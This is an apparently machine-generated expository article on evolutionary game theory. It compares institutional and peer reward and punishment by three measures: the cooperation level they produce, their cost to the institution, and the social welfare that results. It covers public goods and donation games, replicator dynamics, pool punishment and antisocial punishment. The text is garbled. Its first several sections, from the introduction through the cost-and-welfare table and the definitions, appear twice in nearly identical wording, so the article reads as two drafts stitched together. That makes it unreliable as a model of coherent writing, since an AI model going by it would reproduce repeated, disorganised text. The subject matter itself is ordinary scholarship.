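# Reward and punishment in evolutionary models of cooperation: collective outcomes, institutional cost and social welfare

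## The public goods dilemma and three ways to judge an incentive

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of applied mathematics that studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s. Earlier game theory asked what fully rational players would choose, but their version does not require players to reason. A player's payoff stands for reproductive success, so a strategy that earns more leaves more copies of itself (Traulsen and Hauert 2008, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*). The same mathematics fits human culture if people copy others who are doing better than they are, and most work on incentives interprets it this way.

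One of the field's central puzzles is why cooperators survive. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others, while a defector gives up nothing and shares the benefit anyway. One answer is incentives, which reward cooperators or punish defectors until cooperating gives the higher payoff. Researchers have mostly ranked incentives by how much cooperation they produce. But incentives cost money, and punishments hurt the people who receive them, so it also matters how much the provider spends and whether the population ends up better off.

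### Two games with the same trap

In the public goods game, n players may each put an amount c into a pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and then split equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong, Sasaki and Zhang, 2019) uses n = 4, c = 1 and r = 2, so each player gets 0.5 for every unit in the pot. If all four contribute, each ends up with 1. If nobody does, each ends up with 0. If only three contribute, they end up with 0.5 each and the fourth player gets 1.5.

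Whatever the others do, contributing leaves a player 0.5 worse off, because a contributor gives up 1 and gets only 0.5 of it back. This is the payoff gap:

$$g = c - \frac{rc}{n} = 1 - \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

In a mixed group, a defector receives one unit more than a contributor (1.5 against 0.5). A defector who switched to contributing would lose only 0.5, however, because half a unit would come back through the pot. Each contribution adds (r − 1)c = 1 to the group's total, so each defection gains the defector 0.5 and reduces the group's total by 1.

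In the two-player donation game, a cooperator pays c to give the other player b, with b larger than c. Duong and Han (2021) use b = 2 and c = 1 for the numerical examples in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*. With these values, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A defector therefore earns c = 1 more than a cooperator would against the same opponent, whether that opponent cooperates or defects.

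A constant gain from defecting is convenient, but not every dilemma has one. The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting always yields more, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) uses the classic payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator when they meet. With these payoffs, defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the temptation to defect grows as cooperation spreads.

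The gap is also slightly wider in small populations, because a cooperator can't meet themselves and so has one fewer cooperator among their possible partners than a defector has. With 50 players, the gap is about 1.04 in the donation game and 0.53 in the public goods game.

### How strategies spread

For very large populations the standard tool is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let π with a subscript C or D be the average payoff of cooperators or defectors:

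$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_C - \pi_D)$$

The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, and the factor x(1 − x) sets the pace. This factor is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everybody plays the same way, because then there is nobody different to copy. In the public goods game above, the payoff difference is always −0.5, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. A population that begins with 90% cooperators falls to 1% in about 13.6 units of the model's time. Each player who switches earns more than they would have by continuing to cooperate, but the population's average payoff, which here equals x, falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

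Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derives the equation from a model of copying. At each step, a randomly chosen player compares payoffs with another player. If the other earned more, the first copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference; otherwise, the first keeps their own. As the population grows without limit, random fluctuations average out and the dynamics follow the replicator equation. Fontanari shows that a copying probability that is nonlinear in the payoff difference doesn't yield the same equation.

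The usual rule for finite populations is exactly such a curved one. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the Fermi function from statistical physics and used it as the probability that player A, with payoff $f_A$, copies player B, with payoff $f_B$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}$$

The selection intensity β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50% whatever the payoffs. A cooperator who compares itself with a defector earning 0.5 more has a 51% chance of copying the defector at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10. At any finite β, players sometimes copy someone who earns less.

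For two strategies and average payoffs, the choice of rule has a limited effect. In the large-population limit, Traulsen and colleagues' process replaces the payoff difference in the replicator equation with the hyperbolic tangent of β/2 times that difference. The two always have the same sign, so the direction of change and the resting points stay the same and only the speed differs. At weak selection, the process reduces to the replicator equation, up to a change in the unit of time.

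Chance distinguishes finite populations from infinite ones. A lone cooperator among defectors has a small probability of taking over. If players only copy one another, the population eventually becomes uniform and stays that way. Modellers therefore add mutation, so that with a small probability μ a player picks a strategy at random instead of copying someone. The population then never settles permanently, so the useful measure is the share of time it spends in each state.

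When mutations are very rare the answer is short. Duong and Han's result, with s for the amount by which an incentive closes the gap, is

$$\text{cooperation level} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(N-1)(s-g)}}$$

With 50 players, the public goods numbers and β = 0.1, cooperation is about 7% without any incentive, 50% when s equals the gap g, and 91% when s = 1. At β = 1, cooperation without an incentive is close to zero, but s only has to exceed g slightly to produce nearly full cooperation. The incentive enters the formula only through s, so a reward and a punishment that change payoffs by the same amount produce the same cooperation. Any difference between them in this model has to come from their cost to the institution and their effects on people's payoffs.

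For large populations, Dong and colleagues add errors to the replicator equation directly, giving what the literature calls the replicator-mutator equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D) + \frac{\mu}{2}(1-x) - \frac{\mu}{2}x$$

Here f is fitness, a blend of the game payoff and a fixed baseline. The two new terms push the population towards an even split. In their set-up, where the payoff counts for half of fitness, the equation without any incentive settles at about 2% cooperators when μ = 0.01 and about 16% when μ = 0.1. So in models with high mutation, some of the cooperation comes from mutation rather than from any incentive.

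It isn't safe to assume that human mutation rates are tiny. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) reports an experiment in which people played against their immediate neighbours and changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. Duong and Han defend the rare-mutation approximation by arguing that it works well beyond the strict limit. That may be true for the level of cooperation, but estimates of institutional cost are more vulnerable to error, since an institution has to pay to punish every spontaneous defector.

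### Transfer, waste and creation

A reward raises a cooperator's payoff and a punishment lowers a defector's. Peer incentives come from other players at their own cost, institutional ones from a central body with a budget. In either case it helps to separate the spend θ, which is what the provider pays per targeted player, from the impact s, which is the resulting change in that player's payoff. Efficiency is impact divided by spend, written a for reward and â for punishment. (The letters move about between papers. In Duong and Han's article θ is the impact, and the spend is θ/a.)

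Suppose an institution spends 1 unit on rewarding a cooperator. At efficiency 1, the cooperator gains 1 unit and total welfare stays the same. At efficiency 0.5, the cooperator gains 0.5 and total welfare falls by 0.5. At efficiency 1.5, the cooperator gains 1.5 and total welfare rises by 0.5. In general, each rewarded cooperator changes total welfare by (a − 1)θ, where a is the efficiency and θ is the amount the institution spends on the reward (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*).

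Punishment has no such break-even point. The institution pays θ, the defector loses âθ, and nobody receives anything, so each punished defector lowers the total by (1 + â)θ. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, make the same point about punishment between peers. For a fixed θ, higher efficiency increases the loss. If the harm to the defector is instead fixed at s, the loss is s(1 + 1/â), which shrinks as efficiency rises but never drops below s.

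The table below applies this to the four-player public goods game. Every scheme has an impact of 0.6, just enough to outweigh the gap of 0.5, and the institution pays only for the players it targets. Each cell gives the institution's cost, then the group's total payoff minus that cost. Without incentives, the totals would be 1, 3 and 4.

| Scheme (impact 0.6) | Spend per target | 1 cooperator | 3 cooperators | 4 cooperators |
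|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, efficiency 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2; 0.4 | 3.6; 1.2 | 4.8; 1.6 |
| Reward, efficiency 1 | 0.6 | 0.6; 1.0 | 1.8; 3.0 | 2.4; 4.0 |
| Reward, efficiency 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4; 1.2 | 1.2; 3.6 | 1.6; 4.8 |
| Punishment, efficiency 1 | 0.6 | 1.8; −2.6 | 0.6; 1.8 | 0; 4.0 |
| Punishment, efficiency 3 | 0.2 | 0.6; −1.4 | 0.2; 2.2 | 0; 4.0 |

The wasteful reward in the top row leaves the group worse off even when everyone cooperates. Four cooperators are left with 1.6, less than the 3 that three cooperators and an unpunished defector produce without any incentive. Punishment is very costly while defectors are common but costs nothing once they are gone. The case for it therefore depends on the threat deterring defection, so that the institution rarely has to carry it out.

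### Cooperation level, institutional cost and social welfare

The cooperation level is the long-run share of cooperators. In a large population, it is the value at which x settles. In a finite population, it is the average share of cooperators over all possible states, weighted by the time the population spends in each.

Institutional cost is everything the institution spends on incentives over the process studied, but the definitions differ between papers. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, calculate an average cost per step of an endless process. Duong and Han add up the cost of a single episode, which starts when one mutant appears in a uniform population and ends when the population is uniform again. This total depends on how long the episode lasts as well as on the spending at each moment. It also leaves out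 whatever the institution would pay while everybody cooperates, which for a reward is the most expensive state. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Social welfare is the population's total payoff minus everything spent on incentives. In their paper on institutional reward and punishment, Nguyen and colleagues argue for this measure on the grounds that cooperation is worth having only to the extent that it leaves a net benefit after the cost of promoting it. Dong and colleagues use a similar measure, the average fitness of the group at the stable state, and argue that groups with higher fitness outlast groups that merely cooperate more. That argument depends on competition between groups, but their equations model only a single population, so I would rely on Nguyen and colleagues' simpler reason.

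## The public goods dilemma and three ways to judge an incentive

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of applied mathematics that studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s. Earlier game theory had asked what fully rational players would choose, but Maynard Smith and Price removed the assumption that players reason about their choices. As Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a player's payoff stands for reproductive success, so a strategy that earns more leaves more copies of itself. The same mathematics applies to human culture if people copy others who are doing better than they are, and most work on incentives interprets it this way.

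Cooperation is one of the field's central puzzles. A cooperator pays a cost to benefit others, while a defector shares the benefit without paying, so it is hard to explain why cooperators survive. One answer is that somebody rewards cooperators or punishes defectors until cooperating gives the higher payoff. Researchers have mostly ranked these incentives by how much cooperation they produce. But incentives cost money, and punishment also hurts the people punished, so it also matters how much the provider spends and whether the population ends up better off.

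### Two games with the same trap

In the public goods game, n players each choose whether to put an amount c into a pot. The pot grows by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and all n players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong, Sasaki and Zhang, 2019) uses n = 4, c = 1 and r = 2, so each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player. Each player's net payoff is 1 if all four contribute and 0 if nobody does. If three contribute, they each net 0.5 and the fourth player gets 1.5.

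Whatever the others do, contributing leaves a player 0.5 worse off, because a contributor gives up 1 and gets only 0.5 of it back. This is the payoff gap:

$$g = c - \frac{rc}{n} = 1 - \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

The gap is smaller than the payoff difference within a mixed group, where a defector gets 1 unit more than a contributor (1.5 against 0.5). A defector who switched to contributing would recover half a unit through the pot, so its own payoff would fall by only 0.5, while the group's total would rise by (r − 1)c = 1.

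The donation game has two players. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player receives b, with b larger than c. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, use b = 2 and c = 1 in their numerical examples. Two cooperators then earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Against either kind of opponent, a player earns c = 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

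In other dilemmas, the gain from defecting can depend on what the other player does. The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the family of two-player games in which defecting always gives the higher payoff, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026), in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, use the classic payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when a defector exploits a cooperator. With these payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the temptation to defect grows as cooperation spreads.

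The gap is also slightly wider in small populations, because cooperators can't meet themselves and so have one fewer cooperator to meet than defectors do. With 50 players, it is about 1.04 in the donation game and 0.53 in the public goods game.

### How strategies spread

For very large populations the standard tool is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let π with a subscript C or D be the average payoff of cooperators or defectors:

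$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_C - \pi_D)$$

The payoff difference sets the direction of change, since the strategy that earns more spreads. The factor x(1 − x) affects the pace. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everybody plays the same way, because then there is nobody different to copy. In the public goods game above, the payoff difference is always −0.5, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. A population that begins with 90% cooperators falls to 1% in about 13.6 units of the model's time. Each player who switches earns more than they would have by continuing to cooperate, but the population's average payoff, which here equals x, falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

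Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derives the equation from a model of copying. At each step, one randomly chosen player compares payoffs with another. If the other player earned more, the first copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. As the population grows without limit, random fluctuations average out and the dynamics follow the replicator equation. Fontanari shows that the proportionality is essential, because a copying rule that responds nonlinearly to payoff differences doesn't yield the same equation.

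The usual rule for finite populations is nonlinear in just this way. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the Fermi function from statistical physics and used it as the probability that player A, with payoff $f_A$, copies player B, with payoff $f_B$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}$$

The selection intensity β measures how strongly payoffs guide copying. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50% whatever the payoffs. If a cooperator compares itself with a defector who earns 0.5 more, the chance that it copies the defector is 51% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10. At any finite β, players sometimes copy someone who is doing worse.

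For two strategies and average payoffs, using the large-population limit of Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco's process instead of the replicator equation changes the speed of evolution but not its direction or resting points. This limit replaces the payoff difference with the hyperbolic tangent of β/2 times that difference, which always has the same sign. At weak selection, it reduces to the replicator equation, up to a change in the unit of time.

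Chance sets finite populations apart, since a lone cooperator among defectors has a small but nonzero probability of taking over. If players only copy one another, the population must eventually become uniform and stay that way. Modellers therefore add mutation: with a small probability μ, a player picks a strategy at random instead of copying. The population then never settles permanently, so it makes sense to ask what share of the time it spends in each state.

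When mutations are very rare the answer is short. Duong and Han's result, with s for the amount by which an incentive closes the gap, is

$$\text{cooperation level} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(N-1)(s-g)}}$$

With N = 50 players, the public goods numbers and β = 0.1, cooperation is about 7% without any incentive, 50% when s equals the gap g, and 91% when s = 1. At β = 1, cooperation without an incentive is almost zero, but it is nearly full once s is slightly larger than g. Only s appears in the formula, so a reward and a punishment that change payoffs by the same amount produce the same cooperation. In this model, they can differ only in their cost to the institution and their effect on players' payoffs.

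For large populations, Dong and colleagues add errors to the replicator equation directly, which gives the replicator-mutator equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D) + \frac{\mu}{2}(1-x) - \frac{\mu}{2}x$$

Here f is fitness, a blend of the game payoff and a fixed baseline. The two new terms push the population towards an even split. In their set-up, where the payoff counts for half of fitness, the population without any incentive settles at about 2% cooperators when μ = 0.01 and about 16% when μ = 0.1. So in models with high mutation, some of the cooperation comes from random mutation rather than from an incentive.

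Human mutation rates are probably not tiny. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) reports an experiment in which people played against their immediate neighbours and changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. Duong and Han defend the rare-mutation approximation on the ground that it works well beyond the limit of vanishingly small mutation rates. That may be true for the level of cooperation, but the approximation is more likely to fail for institutional cost, because an institution has to pay to punish every spontaneous defector.

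### Transfer, waste and creation

A reward raises a cooperator's payoff and a punishment lowers a defector's. Peer incentives come from other players at their own cost, institutional ones from a central body with a budget. In either case it helps to separate the spend θ, which is what the provider pays per targeted player, from the impact s, which is the resulting change in that player's payoff. Efficiency is impact divided by spend, written a for reward and â for punishment. (The letters move about between papers. In Duong and Han's article θ is the impact, and the spend is θ/a.)

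Suppose an institution spends 1 on rewarding a cooperator. At efficiency 1, the cooperator gains 1 and their combined total is unchanged. At efficiency 0.5, the cooperator gains 0.5 and the other 0.5 is lost. At efficiency 1.5, the cooperator gains 1.5, which can happen when a reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs to provide. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If the institution spends θ on each rewarded cooperator at efficiency a, each reward changes the total by (a − 1)θ.

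Punishment has no such break-even point. The institution pays θ, the defector loses âθ, and nobody receives anything, so each punished defector lowers the total by (1 + â)θ. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, make the same point about punishment between peers. For a fixed spend θ, higher efficiency â increases the loss. For a fixed impact s, the loss is s(1 + 1/â), which shrinks as efficiency rises but never drops below s, the harm to the defector.

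The table below applies this to the four-player public goods game. Every scheme has an impact of 0.6, slightly more than the gap of 0.5, and the institution pays only for the players it targets. Each cell gives the institution's cost, then the group's total payoff minus that cost. Without any incentive, the totals would be 1, 3 and 4.

| Scheme (impact 0.6) | Spend per target | 1 cooperator | 3 cooperators | 4 cooperators |
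|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, efficiency 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2; 0.4 | 3.6; 1.2 | 4.8; 1.6 |
| Reward, efficiency 1 | 0.6 | 0.6; 1.0 | 1.8; 3.0 | 2.4; 4.0 |
| Reward, efficiency 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4; 1.2 | 1.2; 3.6 | 1.6; 4.8 |
| Punishment, efficiency 1 | 0.6 | 1.8; −2.6 | 0.6; 1.8 | 0; 4.0 |
| Punishment, efficiency 3 | 0.2 | 0.6; −1.4 | 0.2; 2.2 | 0; 4.0 |

Even when everyone cooperates, the wasteful reward in the top row leaves a group of four with 1.6, less than the 3 that three cooperators and an unpunished defector produce without any incentive. Punishment is very costly while defectors are common and costs nothing once they have gone. The case for it depends on the threat deterring defection, so that the institution seldom has to punish anyone.

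### Cooperation level, institutional cost and social welfare

The cooperation level is the long-run share of cooperators. In a large population, it is the value at which x stops changing. In a finite population, it is the average share of cooperators across all possible states, weighted by the time the population spends in each.

Institutional cost is everything the institution spends on incentives over the process studied, but papers define it differently. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) calculates the average cost per step of an endless process. Duong and Han add up the cost of a single episode, which starts when one mutant appears in a uniform population and ends when the population is uniform again. This total depends on how long the episode lasts as well as on the spending at each moment. It also leaves out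 whatever the institution would pay while everybody cooperates, which is when a reward costs the most. Cost figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Social welfare is the population's total payoff minus everything spent on incentives. In their paper on institutional reward and punishment, Nguyen and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that cooperation is worth having only to the extent that it leaves a net benefit after the cost of promoting it. Dong and colleagues use a similar measure, the group's average fitness at the stable state, and argue that groups with higher fitness outlast groups that merely cooperate more. That argument depends on competition between groups, but their equations describe a single population, so Nguyen and colleagues' justification is safer. Because social welfare is a sum, it ignores how payoffs are distributed. It can also diverge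 from the cooperation level, as Han and colleagues state in their title.

### Who pays for the institution

Modellers account for the cost of an institution in three different ways, and much of the disagreement over punishment comes from this choice.

Dong and colleagues use a standing fee, which every player pays to the institution before the game begins. The institution then either divides the whole pool among the cooperators as rewards or deducts the same total from the defectors as punishment. Players pay the fee even if there is nobody to punish. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, likewise describe paid third-party punishment as costly even without defectors. With a fee of 0.2 in the four-player game, the pool is 0.8. If all four cooperate, a rewarding institution returns 0.2 to each player and the group keeps its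 total of 4. A punishing institution has no one to punish, so the fees are lost and the total is 3.2. Under the per-target accounting in the table, both schemes gave a total of 4 at efficiency 1.

A fee that everyone must pay lowers all payoffs equally, so it has no effect on which strategy spreads. The fee does matter if players can stay out. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013), players pay an entrance fee to join the game. When a punishing institution's fee is at least as large as the (r − 1)c that each participant would earn under full cooperation, players prefer not to take part.

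Duong and Han assume an outside budget instead. An external decision maker, for which they give the United Nations and the European Union as examples, pays per target and the players pay nothing. In a population of N players with i cooperators, the bill at each step is

$$i\,\theta \;\text{ for reward}, \qquad (N-i)\,\theta \;\text{ for punishment}$$

The cost of rewarding cooperators rises as they multiply, while the cost of punishing defectors falls. With 100 players and 0.6 spent on each player rewarded or punished, rewarding costs 6 when there are 10 cooperators and 54 when there are 90, while punishing costs 54 and 6 in the same two cases. Rewards are therefore cheaper for starting cooperation and punishments for maintaining it. Since the money comes from outside the group, the players' payoffs don't include this cost, and welfare is correct only if the modeller subtracts it. Under a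 standing fee, the payoffs are already net of the cost, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

Vaccario and colleagues fund the scheme by taxing the players' income. Their government takes a fixed fraction of each player's earnings, including bonuses, and must use it to pay bonuses to cooperators, identify them, and repair the damage that defectors do. The budget therefore depends on the behaviour it is supposed to change. With their payoffs, each player earns 1 per game if everyone defects and 3 if everyone cooperates, so the same tax rate raises three times as much from a population of cooperators. Revenue is lowest when everyone defects, which is when the most players need persuading to cooperate.

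## Models in which individuals reward or punish each other

Without an institution, players have to provide the incentives themselves, which reduces their own payoffs. Willingness to reward or punish then becomes a strategy that spreads or dies out as players copy each other. An incentive can be strong enough to make defection unprofitable and still disappear, because players who provide it earn less than those who don't.

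### A gift followed by a fine or a reward

Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, reduced the problem to two players with two decisions each. In their numerical illustration, each player may pay 1 to give the other 3, and may afterwards pay 1 to fine the other 2 for giving nothing. These two decisions make four strategies, and the replicator equation describes how they spread.

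Suppose everybody gives, and a share y of the players would punish anyone who didn't. A player who stops giving saves 1 and loses 2y in fines on average, so defectors do better only if fewer than half would punish. When more than half would, defectors who appear by chance die out. Before they do, fining them lowers the punishers' payoff but not that of the other cooperators, so the share of punishers falls a little each time. When there are no defectors, the two kinds of cooperator earn the same, and their shares drift at random. Eventually the share of punishers falls below half and defectors take over. Cooperation is then hard to restore, because cooperators who punish earn more than defectors who never punish only once they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

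In the reward version, the recipient of a gift may give up 1 to return 2 to the giver. The population ends up in a state where nobody gives. Players who would reward a gift can persist there because they receive no gifts and so lose nothing. If their share rises above half of the population by chance, giving becomes profitable and spreads. The rewarders then have to give up payoff to return gifts, so they decline, and giving declines with them.

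Reputation changes both games. Suppose a cooperator has a 10% chance of finding out that the other player never punishes, and then keeps the gift. A non-punisher now loses 0.3 per cooperator on average, while punishers have no punishing costs as long as everybody gives. Selection now favours punishers, where before only drift acted, and universal cooperation backed by punishment becomes stable. Universal defection remains stable too, so the outcome depends on the starting point. When only these two strategies compete, the cooperative one wins from more than half of the starting points only if the fine exceeds twice the cost of giving plus the cost of punishing, which is 3 with these numbers.

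With reward, reputation matters through a defector's chance of learning that the other player rewards gifts. When this chance is 10%, a rewarder among defectors gains 0.2 on average, so rewarders spread, and then givers do too. But once everybody gives, a player who stops rewarding saves 1 and loses only 0.3 in withheld gifts. Rewarders disappear, then givers, and the cycle starts again. At all of the cycle's resting points, about 22% of players give and half are willing to reward, but random shocks keep the population from staying near any of them.

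Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak concluded that punishment promotes cooperation much better than reward and that both need reputation to work. They compared the two only by how much cooperation they produce. But in their game, two punishing cooperators earn 2 each, whereas two rewarding cooperators would earn 3 each if the population could stay in that state.

### The second-order free rider problem

The weakness in both games is the second-order free rider, who contributes but leaves the cost of rewarding or punishing to others. Han and colleagues isolate it with three strategies. Plain cooperators (C) and defectors (D) face either punishers (P) or rewarders (R). Punishers and rewarders both cooperate, then pay θ to lower a defecting co-player's payoff by s, or to raise a cooperating co-player's payoff by s. With the payoffs of the donation game for b = 2 and c = 1, the row player earns

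$$\begin{array}{c|ccc}
 & C & D & P\\ \hline
C & 1 & -1 & 1\\
D & 2 & 0 & 2-s\\
P & 1 & -1-\theta & 1
\end{array}
\qquad\qquad
\begin{array}{c|ccc}
 & C & D & R\\ \hline
C & 1 & -1 & 1+s\\
D & 2 & 0 & 2\\
R & 1-\theta & -1 & 1-\theta+s
\end{array}$$

In the punishment matrix, the rows for C and P differ only against a defector, where the punisher earns θ less. If a share d of the population defects, punishers earn θd less than plain cooperators. They therefore decline relative to cooperators as long as any defector remains, and the two earn the same once defectors are gone.

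In the reward matrix, cooperators (C) and rewarders (R) earn the same against a defector, but rewarders earn θ less against everyone else. Rewarders therefore earn θ(1 − d) less than cooperators on average, and the gap is largest when everybody cooperates. A peer reward is itself a donation, in which one player gives up θ so that another gains s, and using rewards to solve a cooperation dilemma therefore creates a second dilemma of the same kind.

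This comparison uses θ = 1 and s = 3 and ignores the small correction for finite populations. Against defectors alone, punishers and rewarders each need to make up half of the population to earn more than defectors. Among cooperators, a third of the population must punish, or reward, for a plain cooperator to earn more than a defector. If 90% of a fully cooperative population punish, copying does not change that share. If 90% reward, their share falls to a third in about 2.9 units of time under the replicator equation, and defectors can then invade. So punishment sustains cooperation better than reward even when the two have the same impact and cost.

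### Cooperation and welfare point in different directions

Han and colleagues computed the long-run behaviour of both models for 50 players, a mutation rate of 0.01, a cost of 1, impacts up to 5 and several selection intensities. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, particularly when selection was weak and the impact was large compared with the cost. Reward produced higher social welfare in most cases. As the impact grew, welfare generally rose under reward and usually fell under punishment.

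The payoffs from a single encounter explain much of this. When reward and punishment each have a cost of 1 and an impact of 3, a plain cooperator who meets a defector earns −1 and the defector earns 2, for a joint payoff of 1. If a punisher meets the defector instead, the punisher earns −2 and the defector earns −1, for a joint payoff of −3. Two plain cooperators earn 2 between them, and two rewarders earn 6.

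The same pattern holds across a whole population. With equal shares of plain cooperators, defectors and punishers, the average payoff per game is (5 − s)/9. With rewarders in place of punishers, it is (4 + 2s)/9. At an impact of s = 3, the average is 0.22 with punishers and 1.11 with rewarders. At s = 5, the averages are 0 and 1.56 respectively. Without incentives, the same population would average 0.67. More effective punishment reduces the number of defectors, but mutation keeps supplying new ones, and each of them lowers the population's total payoff by more than before. That fits the paper's finding that higher mutation rates make peer punishment even worse for welfare.

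Not all of the reported cooperation comes from incentives. At the weakest selection, β = 0.001, about two-thirds of players cooperate even when the impact is zero, because copying is almost random and two of the three strategies cooperate. At β = 1, cooperation stays very low for every impact up to 5, and only much larger impacts, in tests up to 100, bring it to a high level. The clear effects of peer incentives appear between these two selection strengths.

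The welfare advantage of reward also depends on rewards being worth more than they cost. At an impact of 1, the average in the example above is 0.67, the same as without incentives.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Punishing second-order free riders as well does not solve the problem, because someone then has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on without end. Second-order free riders can also be hard to identify. When everybody contributes, nobody has to punish, so a peer punisher looks exactly like a plain cooperator.

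Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, compared peer punishment with pool punishment, in which players pay into a sanctioning fund before the game starts. The fund is a rudimentary institution that the players set up and support themselves, and its survival depends only on players copying one another.

Their illustrations use groups of five drawn from 100 players. Each contribution of 1 is tripled and split equally among the other four members, so everybody earns 2 under full cooperation. Players can instead sit out and earn 1. Each peer punisher pays 0.7 to fine a defector 0.7. In a group of three peer punishers, one plain contributor and one defector, the fines reduce the defector's payoff to 0.9, below the contributor's 1.25, but the punishers earn the least, at 0.55 each.

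Pool punishers each pay 0.7 into a fund beforehand, and each defector then loses 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group. If the fund punishes only defectors, a plain contributor among four pool punishers earns 2 while each of them earns 1.3, so second-order free riders, who contribute but don't pay for punishment, spread. But because pool punishers pay in advance, non-payers can be identified even when no one defects. If the fund also fines non-payers, the plain contributor loses 2.8 and is left with −0.8. Peer punishers gain almost nothing from second-order punishment, because they can identify a non-punisher only when there is a defector in the same group.

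The table gives the long-run outcomes for 100 players who always copy higher earners and experiment very rarely. The population is then almost always uniform, so the average payoff follows from how long each uniform state lasts.

| Available punishment | Long-run population | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% contributors, 25% defectors, 50% sitting out | 1.0 |
| Peer | 94% peer punishers | 1.94 |
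| Pool, defectors only | 14% pool punishers, the rest split evenly among the other three strategies | 1.04 |
| Pool, also fines non-payers | 100% pool punishers | 1.3 |
| Peer and pool, defectors only | 95% peer punishers | 1.95 |
| Peer and pool, also fines non-payers | 100% pool punishers | 1.3 |

Pool punishment therefore replaces peer punishment only if it also punishes second-order free riders, and it then lowers the population's income by about a third. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability. The trade looks poor in the table, since peer punishment's occasional breakdowns lower the average by only about 0.05. It looks better when players explore more. At an exploration rate of around 0.01, cooperation under peer punishment collapses and most players sit out, whereas pool punishment withstands much higher rates. Laboratory players do seem to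 explore often, so the limit of rare exploration probably overstates how well peer punishment works.

Every cooperative outcome in the table depends on the option to sit out. Without it, defectors take over under either form of punishment. When most players defect, sitting out earns 1 instead of 0, so players leave, and a few contributors or punishers can then start a profitable group among those who remain. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues had already used the same option in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007) to explain how peer punishment, which is stable once it is the norm, could get started even though a lone punisher among defectors does badly.

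*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* models very large populations, in which players cycle endlessly among contributing, defecting and sitting out unless some can also set up a reward fund. When they can, rewarders first displace the players sitting out and take over nearly the whole population, and pool punishers then displace the rewarders. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, Salahshour (2021) follows the public goods game with a second game over a shared punishment pool, and reports that punishment evolves without any separate mechanism to favour cooperation.

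### When defectors can punish and reward too

The models described so far assume that only cooperators reward or punish, and that they reward only cooperators and punish only defectors. In experiments, however, some low contributors pay to punish high contributors, which researchers call antisocial punishment.

In *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) let every player punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and players who sit out, which gives 24 strategies instead of the four in earlier models. Across 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs, cooperation averaged 34% without punishment, 87% when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished, and 34% with all 24 strategies.

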